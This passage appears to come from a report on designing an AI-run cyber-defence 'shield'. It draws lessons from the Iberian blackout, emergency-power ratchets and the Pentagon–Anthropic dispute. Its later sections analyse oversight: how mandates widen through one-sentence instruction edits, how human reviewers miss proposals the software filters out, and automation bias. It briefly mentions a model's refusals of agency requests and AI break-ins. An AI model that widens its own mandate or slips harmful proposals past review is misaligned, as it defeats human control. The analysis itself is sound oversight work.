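On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. In its final report, summarized in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel concluded that many weaknesses had interacted and that none of them alone would have brought the system down.

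The blackout was a failure of voltage control. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which equipment in an alternating-current grid can produce or absorb. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that producing reactive power raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded transmission line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

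In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, power on the grid twice began to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol by connecting more lines, reducing Spain's exports to France and changing the settings of a direct-current link between the two countries. The oscillations died down, but the lines were now carrying less power, so the voltage rose, though it was still within the permitted range. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, urges other countries to look for side effects in their own prepared responses.

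Spanish rules also required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they generated, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, put the ratio at about 0.2 for a typical setting. When large plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) in the final minute, they therefore absorbed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) less, just as the voltage was climbing.

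The main timings below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (briefing slides, 2026) and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output, smaller ones lose another 208 MW, and the voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada that is delivering 355 MW |
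| 12:33:16 | Solar plants delivering 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants delivering 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the system collapses |

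Overvoltage protection is meant to prevent equipment damage. But the plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr, so disconnecting them raised the voltage at neighbouring plants. Further trips had the same effect. The third wave of disconnections ended 21 seconds after the Granada trip.

Load shedding, the last line of defence, probably made things worse. Like the rerouting service, it solved its own problem but aggravated one elsewhere in the system. When generators fail, the grid's frequency drops, and load shedding cuts off customers to bring demand back into line with supply. It worked as designed, but customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, and Bialek explains that cutting it off pushed the voltage higher and led to more trips.

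The blackout is only partly a case of sound parts making an unsound whole. The operators followed their protocol, load shedding met its requirements, and the renewable plants absorbed reactive power in the ratio the rules set. But Power Magazine reports that some generators had set their protection to trip below the required voltage and that several large conventional plants gave less voltage support than they should have. The cause of many trips is still unknown. According to Bialek, the Spanish regulator began investigating alleged infringements by the grid operator and several power companies in April 2026. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had said that its defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. It had an interest in saying so, but the panel later reached much the same conclusion about the defence plans.

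The rules themselves are a clearer example. Spain let the voltage on its 400-kilovolt grid rise as high as 435 kilovolts, but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage. The operator and the generators could all have obeyed these rules and still had no margin between permitted operation and mass disconnection. In Portugal the upper limit was 420 kilovolts, and no generators there tripped before 12:33:18, but the country lost power along with Spain.

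A component that could only refuse would have been a poor fix here, because refusing to let plants disconnect would have exposed their equipment to damaging voltages. The grid needed equipment that could absorb reactive power within seconds, and the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves could have prevented the cascade. Spain already had some of this equipment, in the form of shunt reactors. According to ENTSO-E, about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and did not have time. A limit on the total is therefore enough only where leaving things as they are is reasonably safe. Elsewhere, the shield also needs a fast way to counteract the disturbance.

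### Two sets of orders

Components can also do harm by giving opposite orders. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. Each carried a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and coordinates with the other plane's system, so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. The passenger jet's system instructed its crew to climb, but the air traffic controller, who did not know this, told them to descend. They followed the controller. The cargo plane's crew also descended, as their own system instructed, and the two aircraft collided.

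The automatic advice was safe if both crews followed it, and the controller's instruction was safe if the other plane held its altitude. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the automatic advice when the two conflict. In a shield, an isolation service and a repair service might send the same switch opposite orders, each with a valid signature. The switch needs an equally clear rule about which order to follow, and the other services need to know that rule.

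### When the components are AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies what can go wrong when AI systems interact. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which systems with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict between systems with different goals and from collusion. The two network services are a case of miscoordination. The loop between them is an example of what the paper calls destabilising dynamics, in which systems that adapt to one another create dangerous feedback. The paper lists emergent agency as a separate risk, so its classification also allows for harm without a collective goal.

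Hammond and colleagues warn that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and that errors that are acceptable in one system may compound across a network. Most AI safety research still concerns single systems, but more and more proposals for safer AI combine several. Hammond and colleagues cite Drexler's 2019 report as an example.

They also argue that aligning each system with its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. Two countries might each run a shield. If one shield blocks suspicious traffic from across the border, the other may treat the sudden loss of contact as an attack and block traffic in return, even though both are doing what their owners wanted.

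Errors can grow within a single shield as well. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reviews research in which one compromised agent spread harmful behaviour through a network, and in which false information persisted and grew as agents passed it on. Even honest, accurate components can produce this effect. In the earlier example of a criminal group that announces an attack, the announcement multiplied the odds of a real infection by 25, which raised the probability from 1 percent to about 20 percent. Suppose two services pass on the same announcement in different words, and a third treats them as independent reports. It multiplies the odds by 25 twice:

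(0.01 / 0.99) × 25 × 25 ≈ 6.3, or a probability of about 86 percent

Each calculation is correct if its inputs are independent. But if the third service counts repeated messages from one source as separate evidence, the shield might isolate a hospital because of a single threat that is probably a bluff. Attaching the original source to every message would let the third service detect the repetition. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues does not cover such interactions between services.

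This research shows the danger is real but gives little idea of how often such failures would occur in a working shield. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents were still relatively rare, and that those in use often worked in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Electricity grids have a much longer record, yet the Iberian cascade was the first of its kind in continental Europe.

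### What verification can cover

Engineers can already prove a lot about the simple parts of a shield. Each of the 20 network segments is either connected or cut off, so the network has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states. A computer can check them all and would quickly find the loop. For a network of 1,000 separately controlled computers, the number of states has about 300 digits. That is too many to check, so engineers have to simplify, for instance by tracking only how many computers are missing.

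Contracts reduce the work further. A shield with 50 services has 1,225 pairs of services and 19,600 groups of three, too many to test together thoroughly. Engineers instead check each service against its own contract and then check that the contracts fit together. They must repeat the second check after every update. If a supplier lowered the isolation threshold from 20 to 15 percent to catch attacks sooner, three missing segments, instead of four, would be enough to start the cascade.

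Albustami and Taha have developed a check for grids that covers much of the interaction behind the Iberian blackout. For each possible event, such as the loss of a power plant, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay in the short time before the relay acts. It then predicts which relays will trip next and, if the available equipment is sufficient, finds the cheapest fast action that would prevent it. If it lacks the data to decide whether a plant is safe, it reports that instead of assuming the plant is safe, which would be good practice for a shield too.

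In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the check flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relays' reaction time, and it never declared a plant safe that then tripped within that time. But Albustami and Taha tested the method only in simulation, and they designed it after the blackout, when they already knew what to look for. It does not cover cascades that spread through overloaded lines or falling frequency. There may have been earlier warnings, though. According to Power Magazine, the expert panel found the blackout's root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe.

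A check of this kind covers only the components on its list. Rooftop solar systems contributed to the Iberian blackout, but grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of them. Owners may also keep their components' settings secret. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the panel investigating the blackout had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network operators and generating companies, even after the collapse and with a legal mandate. Companies and governments would probably be even more reluctant to disclose how their cyber defences work.

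AI services are harder to verify than relays. A relay's behaviour follows from a short formula, but nobody can check how a large language model will respond to every possible input. Engineers can prove that the software around the model will never install a filter that blocks more than 1 percent of traffic, but not that the model will choose the right 1 percent or that its criteria for abnormal traffic will match a hospital's needs. The guarantees in such a service's contract therefore have to come mostly from limits enforced outside the model.

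Where designers can't prove an assumption in advance, they can monitor it during operation. In the hospital example, a monitor could suspend the isolation service's automatic authority as soon as a fourth segment goes missing and pass the decision to the duty officer. That would work well in a cascade that takes 16 more minutes, but in Spain people would have had 21 seconds. In a cascade that fast, the shield has to switch to an automatic fallback, and engineers have to check the fallback's assumptions about the other components too.

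## How a limited mandate grows during an emergency

A shield's mandate lists the threats it may act on and the actions it may take. Engineers can verify that a shield stays within its mandate, but people can rewrite the mandate, and they are most likely to do so during or just after an attack. Each change may be reasonable on its own, but a shield that began by disconnecting infected hospital computers for 15 minutes could end up with powers that nobody would have given it at the start.

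### Six routes to a wider mandate

The least visible change is a lower alarm threshold. If a false alarm costs F and a missed attack costs M, cutting off a computer is worthwhile when the probability of infection exceeds

F / (F + M)

When a false alarm and a missed attack do equal harm, the threshold is 50 percent. But a security chief gets the blame for a missed attack, while patients and nurses bear most of the disruption from a false alarm. If the chief feels only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm, F, the formula gives a threshold of about 9 percent. Raising it again is unattractive because whoever approves the change will be blamed for the next missed attack. Staff can check whether a disconnected computer was infected, but not whether the infection would have spread, so they can't easily show that the lower threshold was unnecessary.

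Operators can also add a new category of threat, such as leaks of patient records. This helps officials who have no system of their own for handling the problem, and the supplier can charge for the extra work. Once those officials rely on the shield, they stop maintaining alternatives, so removing the category would leave that threat unaddressed.

Other organizations may want the shield's data. Login records that help trace malware also show who was in the building, which gives the police evidence they could not easily have collected themselves. Deleting the original records later doesn't delete the copies the police hold, and prosecutors may need some of those copies for trials.

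New actuators let the shield do more about the threats it already covers. If it can switch off drug pumps remotely, emergency teams can respond faster and the manufacturer makes a sale. By the time the emergency ends, the hospital has paid for the equipment and reorganized its routines around it. Removing it would cost more for no visible benefit.

Removing a slow approval step pleases almost everyone at first, because the shield responds sooner, the hospital saves a salary, and the duty officer is no longer woken at night. A few years later, there may be nobody left who knows how to judge a containment plan. Serious attacks are rare, so the shield will probably have a clean record without the officer even if it is unsafe.

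Temporary powers can also last through repeated renewal. The people who use a power usually advise on whether they still need it. A year without attacks may mean that the threat has passed or that the power is working, and the people using it have reason to prefer the second explanation. If each annual renewal had a 95 percent chance of passing, about 60 percent of temporary powers would still exist after ten years.

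### When widening takes one sentence

A conventional malware classifier can't look for leaked records until developers collect examples, retrain it and test it. That takes time, during which people can object. But an operator can widen the task of a general model narrowed by instructions just by editing those instructions. Adding "and report staff who send unusual messages" would take ten seconds, and the model would probably do a passable job immediately.

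The operator could delete the words as quickly as they were added, but only once someone notices them. A hospital might require months of review for a new surveillance system but none for a change of wording.

Designers could close this gap by treating the instructions as part of the mandate. The authorizer would sign a digital fingerprint of the approved instructions, and actuators would reject requests from a service running any other version. A service that only reports on people needs no actuator, so the databases it reads would have to make the same check.

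### What governments do with emergency powers

In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grows during each major crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back to its earlier path. In this "ratchet", some agencies and laws outlast the crisis, along with the precedents they set, and people come to accept what they would once have resisted.

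The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule object that the ratchet theory does not convincingly explain why powers should grow easily but not shrink. The United States did give up rationing and most price controls after the Second World War. Government has also grown for reasons that have little to do with crises, such as ageing populations, so it is hard to tell how much the ratchet adds to that growth. Higgs's thesis probably describes a common tendency with many exceptions.

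The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared emergency provisions across countries and found that natural disasters of similar severity kill more people where the constitution gives the executive more advantages in an emergency. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. They also found that human rights suffer more where it is easier to declare an emergency. These correlations may reflect other differences between countries, but they cast doubt on the assumption that broader emergency powers at least save lives.

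American law shows how little an expiry date can do to end an emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Dozens are in force, and every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the one that Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Most provide the legal basis for foreign sanctions, so their number overstates their effect on life at home. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's consent, but it changed the procedure after a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, and the president can now veto its decision. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

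South Korea had a better rule, under which the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the general he put in charge banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Soldiers broke into the parliament building, and some members climbed fences to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

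The rule worked partly because the Assembly needed neither the president's consent nor a court case, and partly because soldiers were reluctant to use force against the people voting. An actuator that executes every correctly signed order would not provide that restraint. In a shield, the vote itself would have to stop the machinery, for instance by cancelling the keys that sign permissions. The shield should also be unable to cut off the voters' communications.

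### Protective data put to new uses

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones exchanged coded signals over Bluetooth, and the health ministry could turn the codes into phone numbers. Ministers assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already sought it in a murder case.

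The general law on criminal procedure already gave the police access, and the limit was only an assurance, so no one had needed to widen the system's mandate. After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law the next month that restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime. The law still allowed more than people had agreed to when they installed the app, though less than the police could do before.

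Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, changed more slowly and without a comparable emergency. It began operating in 2003 to help determine which country should handle an asylum claim. Since 2015, a law passed in 2013 has allowed police forces and Europol to search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, provided they meet certain conditions, such as checking other databases first. A 2024 law added facial images and lowered the minimum age for data collection from 14 to six.

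The police gained access to personal data in both cases, but the people who lost privacy differed greatly in influence. Singapore's government needed the public to keep using TraceTogether, so it had to respond to their anger. Asylum seekers have to give their fingerprints and can't vote in the countries that take them in. A shield's mandate will probably grow fastest where it affects people who lack the power to object.

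### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers could in principle enforce an AI service's limits when a government wants to exceed them. A dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tested this.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

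On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. As the court noted, the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws.

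The department mainly argues that the government, acting within the law, decides how the military operates, and that no contractor should hold a veto. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, stated that Anthropic's leaders had told it to call them in real time if it ever needed an exception. A shield's operators would have good reason to reject such a condition, because the time available to respond to an attack could run out while they waited on the phone. The department also feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary. Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and the California court found that Anthropic had worked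 promptly to resolve the problem.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department switch suppliers.

In August, the California court ruled that the designation under one of the laws was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a law that covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that it manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain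 uses. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, it made no difference that Anthropic may be unable to reach the model after deployment. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld is still in force. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply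 Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic has kept its two limits so far, but few suppliers could absorb the loss it estimates. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business and that it raised $81.3 billion in its November stock market listing.

The limits also cover only Anthropic's product. Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns, so it could seek the same capabilities elsewhere. Even when the department was using Claude, the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

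If the appeals ruling stands, a government could exclude a supplier for training a shield service to refuse tasks outside its mandate, which would give suppliers a reason to leave such limits out. Laws that bind the government would be more dependable than a supplier's terms. They would also answer the department's strongest objection, since legislators have a democratic authority to limit the military that company executives lack.

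### Limits that might hold

An expiry date is useful only if renewing a power takes more effort than letting it lapse. The American rule fails this test because the president both uses and renews the emergency powers. Requiring a vote helps, but legislatures often renew powers too. Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent. Three others stayed in force until 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another extension.

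The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal of a state of emergency harder than the one before. A simple majority of the legislature could approve an emergency for two months. Extending it by another two months would take 60 percent, the next extension 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. An emergency with the steady support of 75 percent of legislators would therefore last six months.

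Ackerman's rule, which requires a larger majority each time emergency powers are renewed, would do little at the height of a panic, when a bill can easily get 80 percent. The Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. The rule relies on support fading as the danger recedes. It also lets a small minority end powers that people still need, or demand favours for keeping them. In a shield, five officials might hold signing keys, with emergency powers requiring three signatures for the first day, four for the next week and all five after that. Once all five are required, an attacker could end those powers by disabling one key, so the rule should apply only to emergency powers, not to the ordinary playbook.

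A separate body should declare emergencies, because a shield's operators could otherwise enlarge their own mandate by declaring one. A fast attack leaves no time to consult that body first, but the extra powers could start automatically and lapse within minutes unless it confirms them. To make that decision, the body needs evidence besides the shield's own assessment.

The firmest limit on a mandate is an actuator that physically can't exceed it. A switch connected only to a hospital ward's internet line can't turn off the ward's ventilators, whatever instructions or signatures it receives. Someone who wants to control the ventilators has to buy and install new equipment, which takes time and is easier to notice than an edit to the mandate.

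An emergency system can limit later uses of its data by not collecting it in a usable form. The contact-tracing system that Apple and Google developed in 2020 compared random codes on people's own phones, and no ministry held a key linking the codes to names. Health officials complained that they learned too little from it about how the virus was spreading. A limit that keeps data from being useful to the police may also make it less useful to epidemiologists.

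### When the threat is new

Rigid limits can lead to deaths. If malware is quietly changing drug doses, and the shield may disconnect computers but has no way to stop pumps, patients could die even though the shield does everything it is allowed to do.

People can still take actions that a shield isn't allowed to take. A nurse, for example, can stop a pump by hand. The legal scholar Oren Gross has argued that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes have to break the law openly and then let the public judge whether they were right. Relying on people in this way allows exceptional action without permanently expanding the machine's powers. But it is slow, and nurses can't reach every pump in a country within a minute.

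People can also widen the mandate lawfully if there is time to debate the change, as there is in most epidemics. They could authorize a single action, such as pausing one model of pump, and have the authorization expire after a few hours.

The objection is strongest for a threat that is both fast and unforeseen. In such cases, people will sometimes die under a narrow mandate who would have lived under a broad one. But a broad mandate can also lead to deaths through mistakes and misuse. Suppose an attack that only the broad mandate could stop has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year and would kill 10,000 people. The extra powers would then save an average of 100 lives a year, and they would do more harm than good if wrongful shutdowns killed more than 100 people a year on average.

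Nobody knows the real figures, and a threat to civilization could kill far more than 10,000 people. But the same powers could do damage on that scale if someone took control of them. So physical limits make the most sense for actions such as shutting down every hospital at once, where misuse could be as bad as the attack. For milder actions, such as pausing one model of pump, a limit that officials can lift for a few hours is probably enough.

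## People and institutions as the coordinating layer

People could do the work of an orchestrator. AI services would detect, predict and propose, and human officers would divide the tasks, settle conflicts and decide what to do next. Fire departments already coordinate this way, and so do the bodies that watch for asteroids and epidemics. Their record suggests the arrangement works well when there is time and everyone can see the same evidence.

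### The Incident Command System

In autumn 1970, wildfires in southern California killed 16 people in 13 days. The fire departments that came to help used different terms and command structures and had no common plan. In response, they and their partner agencies developed the Incident Command System (ICS), which American emergency services now use for everything from road accidents to hurricanes.

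The Incident Command System (ICS) divides the work into five functions. Command sets the objectives, operations carries them out, planning gathers information and tracks resources, logistics finds supplies, and finance records the costs. Job titles mean the same thing everywhere, so a planning chief from another state can start work on arrival. Each person reports to only one supervisor, and each supervisor has three to seven subordinates, ideally about five.

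The structure grows and shrinks with the event. The emergency manager Ernest Vendrell explains that one person can handle all five functions in a small incident, while a large one may need a full staff. If malware infects a single ward at night, the hospital's duty officer can do everything. If it spreads, she might hand operations to a network engineer and planning to an analyst who consults the predictor, then close those posts once the outbreak is over.

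When several agencies have legal authority over an incident, their leaders form a unified command. They agree on one set of objectives and one plan, but each still commands their own staff. A hospital group, its Internet provider and the police could work together like this without surrendering their powers to each other or to a machine.

Each plan covers a fixed period, often 12 hours, after which people have to write a new one. The coordinating layer therefore stops unless people renew it, unlike an orchestrator that runs continuously. A command team pursues a goal and adapts its actions to their effects, so the team and its AI services together are still an agent by the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed. But the goal now belongs to people, who can refuse an order and can be replaced.

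Unlike a playbook, a formal system like ICS can stay flexible. In 2001, the organizational researchers Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts described how this worked in a fire department they had studied. Commanders built only as much of the structure as they needed. Officers switched roles during an incident, and authority over a decision could pass to whoever had the relevant expertise, regardless of rank. Trained crews could improvise within limits, and commanders worked to keep a shared picture of the fire.

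Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) were less optimistic in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*. They examined nine disasters in which federal search and rescue teams took part, and found ICS useful for a range of emergency work. It worked best when the responders already belonged to one community, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements emerged. They concluded that the US government's decision to make ICS the basis of its national system for managing all kinds of disaster probably would not succeed as intended.

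A new kind of attack on thousands of companies would violate all three conditions. The people in charge would often be strangers, the task would be unfamiliar, and many organizations outside the formal structure would act on their own. Joint training could fix the first problem, but the other two are part of what makes an attack novel.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In asteroid defence, different bodies issue warnings, plan missions and decide whether to launch them. Telescopes in many countries find the asteroids, and software calculates their orbits. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space institutions, issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of space agencies, advises on ways to deflect or study an asteroid. Neither group can order a launch, so states make that decision.

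The two groups agreed on thresholds in advance:

| Step | Probability of impact | Size of the asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| States start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Early estimates put it at 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, with a possible impact on 22 December 2032. The estimated probability of impact passed 1 percent a month later, and IAWN issued its warning on 29 January 2025. SMPAG discussed the asteroid in early February and decided it was too soon to recommend a mission. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. By 24 February, further observations had reduced it to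 0.004 percent.

Astronomers had expected a pattern like this. If an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long with equal probability, and the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of it, the probability of impact is 1 percent. If new observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the probability doubles to 2 percent. It keeps rising as the line shrinks, until the line no longer includes the Earth and the probability falls to zero. A script set to launch a spacecraft at 3 percent would have launched it unnecessarily.

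The asteroid's chance of still hitting the Moon reached 4.3 percent in June 2025. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out that impact too.

The warning came 33 days after discovery and the all-clear 26 days later, which was fast enough for a possible impact almost eight years away. But the episode tested only the easier half of the system, because SMPAG never had to recommend a mission and no government had to pay for one. A deflection that falls short could also move the point of impact from one country to another, and no international body has the authority to impose that risk. In 2024, NASA ran an exercise with an imaginary asteroid that had a 72 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years. Participants wanted to learn more about the asteroid quickly but doubted that governments would fund a reconnaissance spacecraft before the danger was more certain.

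### Health emergencies

A government can hide an outbreak from other countries, but not an asteroid, which their telescopes can detect. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, therefore require governments to assess a suspicious event within 48 hours and, if it could be an international emergency, to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24. In an epidemic like early Covid-19, the number of cases would double once in those three days.

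Amendments to the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to carry out the regulations, but left the reporting deadlines unchanged. WHO's director-general can declare an emergency even if the affected country objects, but WHO needs that country's consent to investigate on its territory, and its recommendations are not binding. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they do not apply to it.

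In practice, the slowest steps have come after the first report. WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency, and the director-general declared one on 30 January. In the week between the meeting and the declaration, confirmed cases worldwide rose from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because laboratories were testing more people. Many governments then waited until March to take strong measures.

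Better software would not have removed most of this delay. A country that reports an outbreak can expect other countries to restrict its travel and trade, so it has a reason to wait until it is sure. A shield that depends on governments to supply evidence would have the same problem, however quickly its services analysed that evidence.

### The US-China incident channel

As with disease outbreaks, and unlike with asteroids, the evidence of an AI incident is first held by whoever has the most to lose by sharing it. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling such incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

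Such a channel could help a shield even if it were too slow to stop an attack. If one country's shield misclassified another's filters as an attack, a quick message could keep the error from escalating. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that American and Chinese experts warn leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's intrusion was a deliberate attack.

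The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and which exchange notifications around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that these centres report on what governments themselves do, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. Some recent break-ins by AI models became public only because the companies reported them.

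Both governments would therefore first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, as the consultant Paul Triolo argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. They would then need a shared threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country could be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel might be used often under Triolo's standard but go unused for years under Chan's, which would give its staff little practice.

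There is no public sign that anyone has used the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. The two presidents met in Shenzhen two days later and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

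US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It is also unclear whether an automatic response to a cyberattack would count as a major operation. In the same report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

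### What twenty officers can review

Suppose a national shield has 20 officers on duty, and each can properly review six proposals an hour, or one every ten minutes. Together they can review

20 × 6 = 120 proposals an hour

During a large attack, the AI services might raise 3,000 proposals an hour. The officers would see only 120 of them, or 4 percent, and software would have to select which. That selection would determine which proposals escape review if the shield automatically approves the rest, or which have any chance of approval if it refuses them. In both cases, whoever wrote the selection rule would hold much of the power, even if the shield's rules assign the decisions to people.

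If officers see only the proposals with the highest predicted harm, they will never see those whose danger the predictor underestimates, which most need a second opinion. A safer rule would also use facts that simple code can check. For instance, officers could see every action that affects more than 40 computers or any device on the life-support list, whatever harm the predictor estimates.

They could also check a random sample. Suppose they reserve 20 of their 120 reviews each hour for proposals that the software did not select, and that 1 percent of those are harmful. In a day they would check 480, and the chance of finding at least one harmful proposal would be

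1 − 0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 99 percent

This would almost certainly reveal a problem with the selection, but it would catch only about five of the nearly 700 harmful proposals that the software let through that day.

Reading everything would take 500 officers. With one supervisor for every five people, they would need another 125 supervisors in four layers. The shield's operators would have to staff all these posts day and night, even though emergencies are rare.

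Grouping the proposals is more promising. If 2,000 of them would isolate computers running the same malicious program, an officer can approve that response once, with a limit on how many computers it covers. A fire incident commander similarly sets an objective without approving how each hose is used. A harmful proposal could go unnoticed in a group of sensible ones, so code outside the AI services should check that each proposal meets the condition the officer approved.

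### When reviewers defer to the machine

People who review a proposal don't necessarily judge it independently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

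If officers saw a random 4 percent of all proposals and caught the harmful ones among them at that 46 percent rate, they would stop fewer than 2 percent of all harmful proposals. Mammograms differ from containment plans, and the study was small, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that people can have much less control than the number of proposals they see would suggest.

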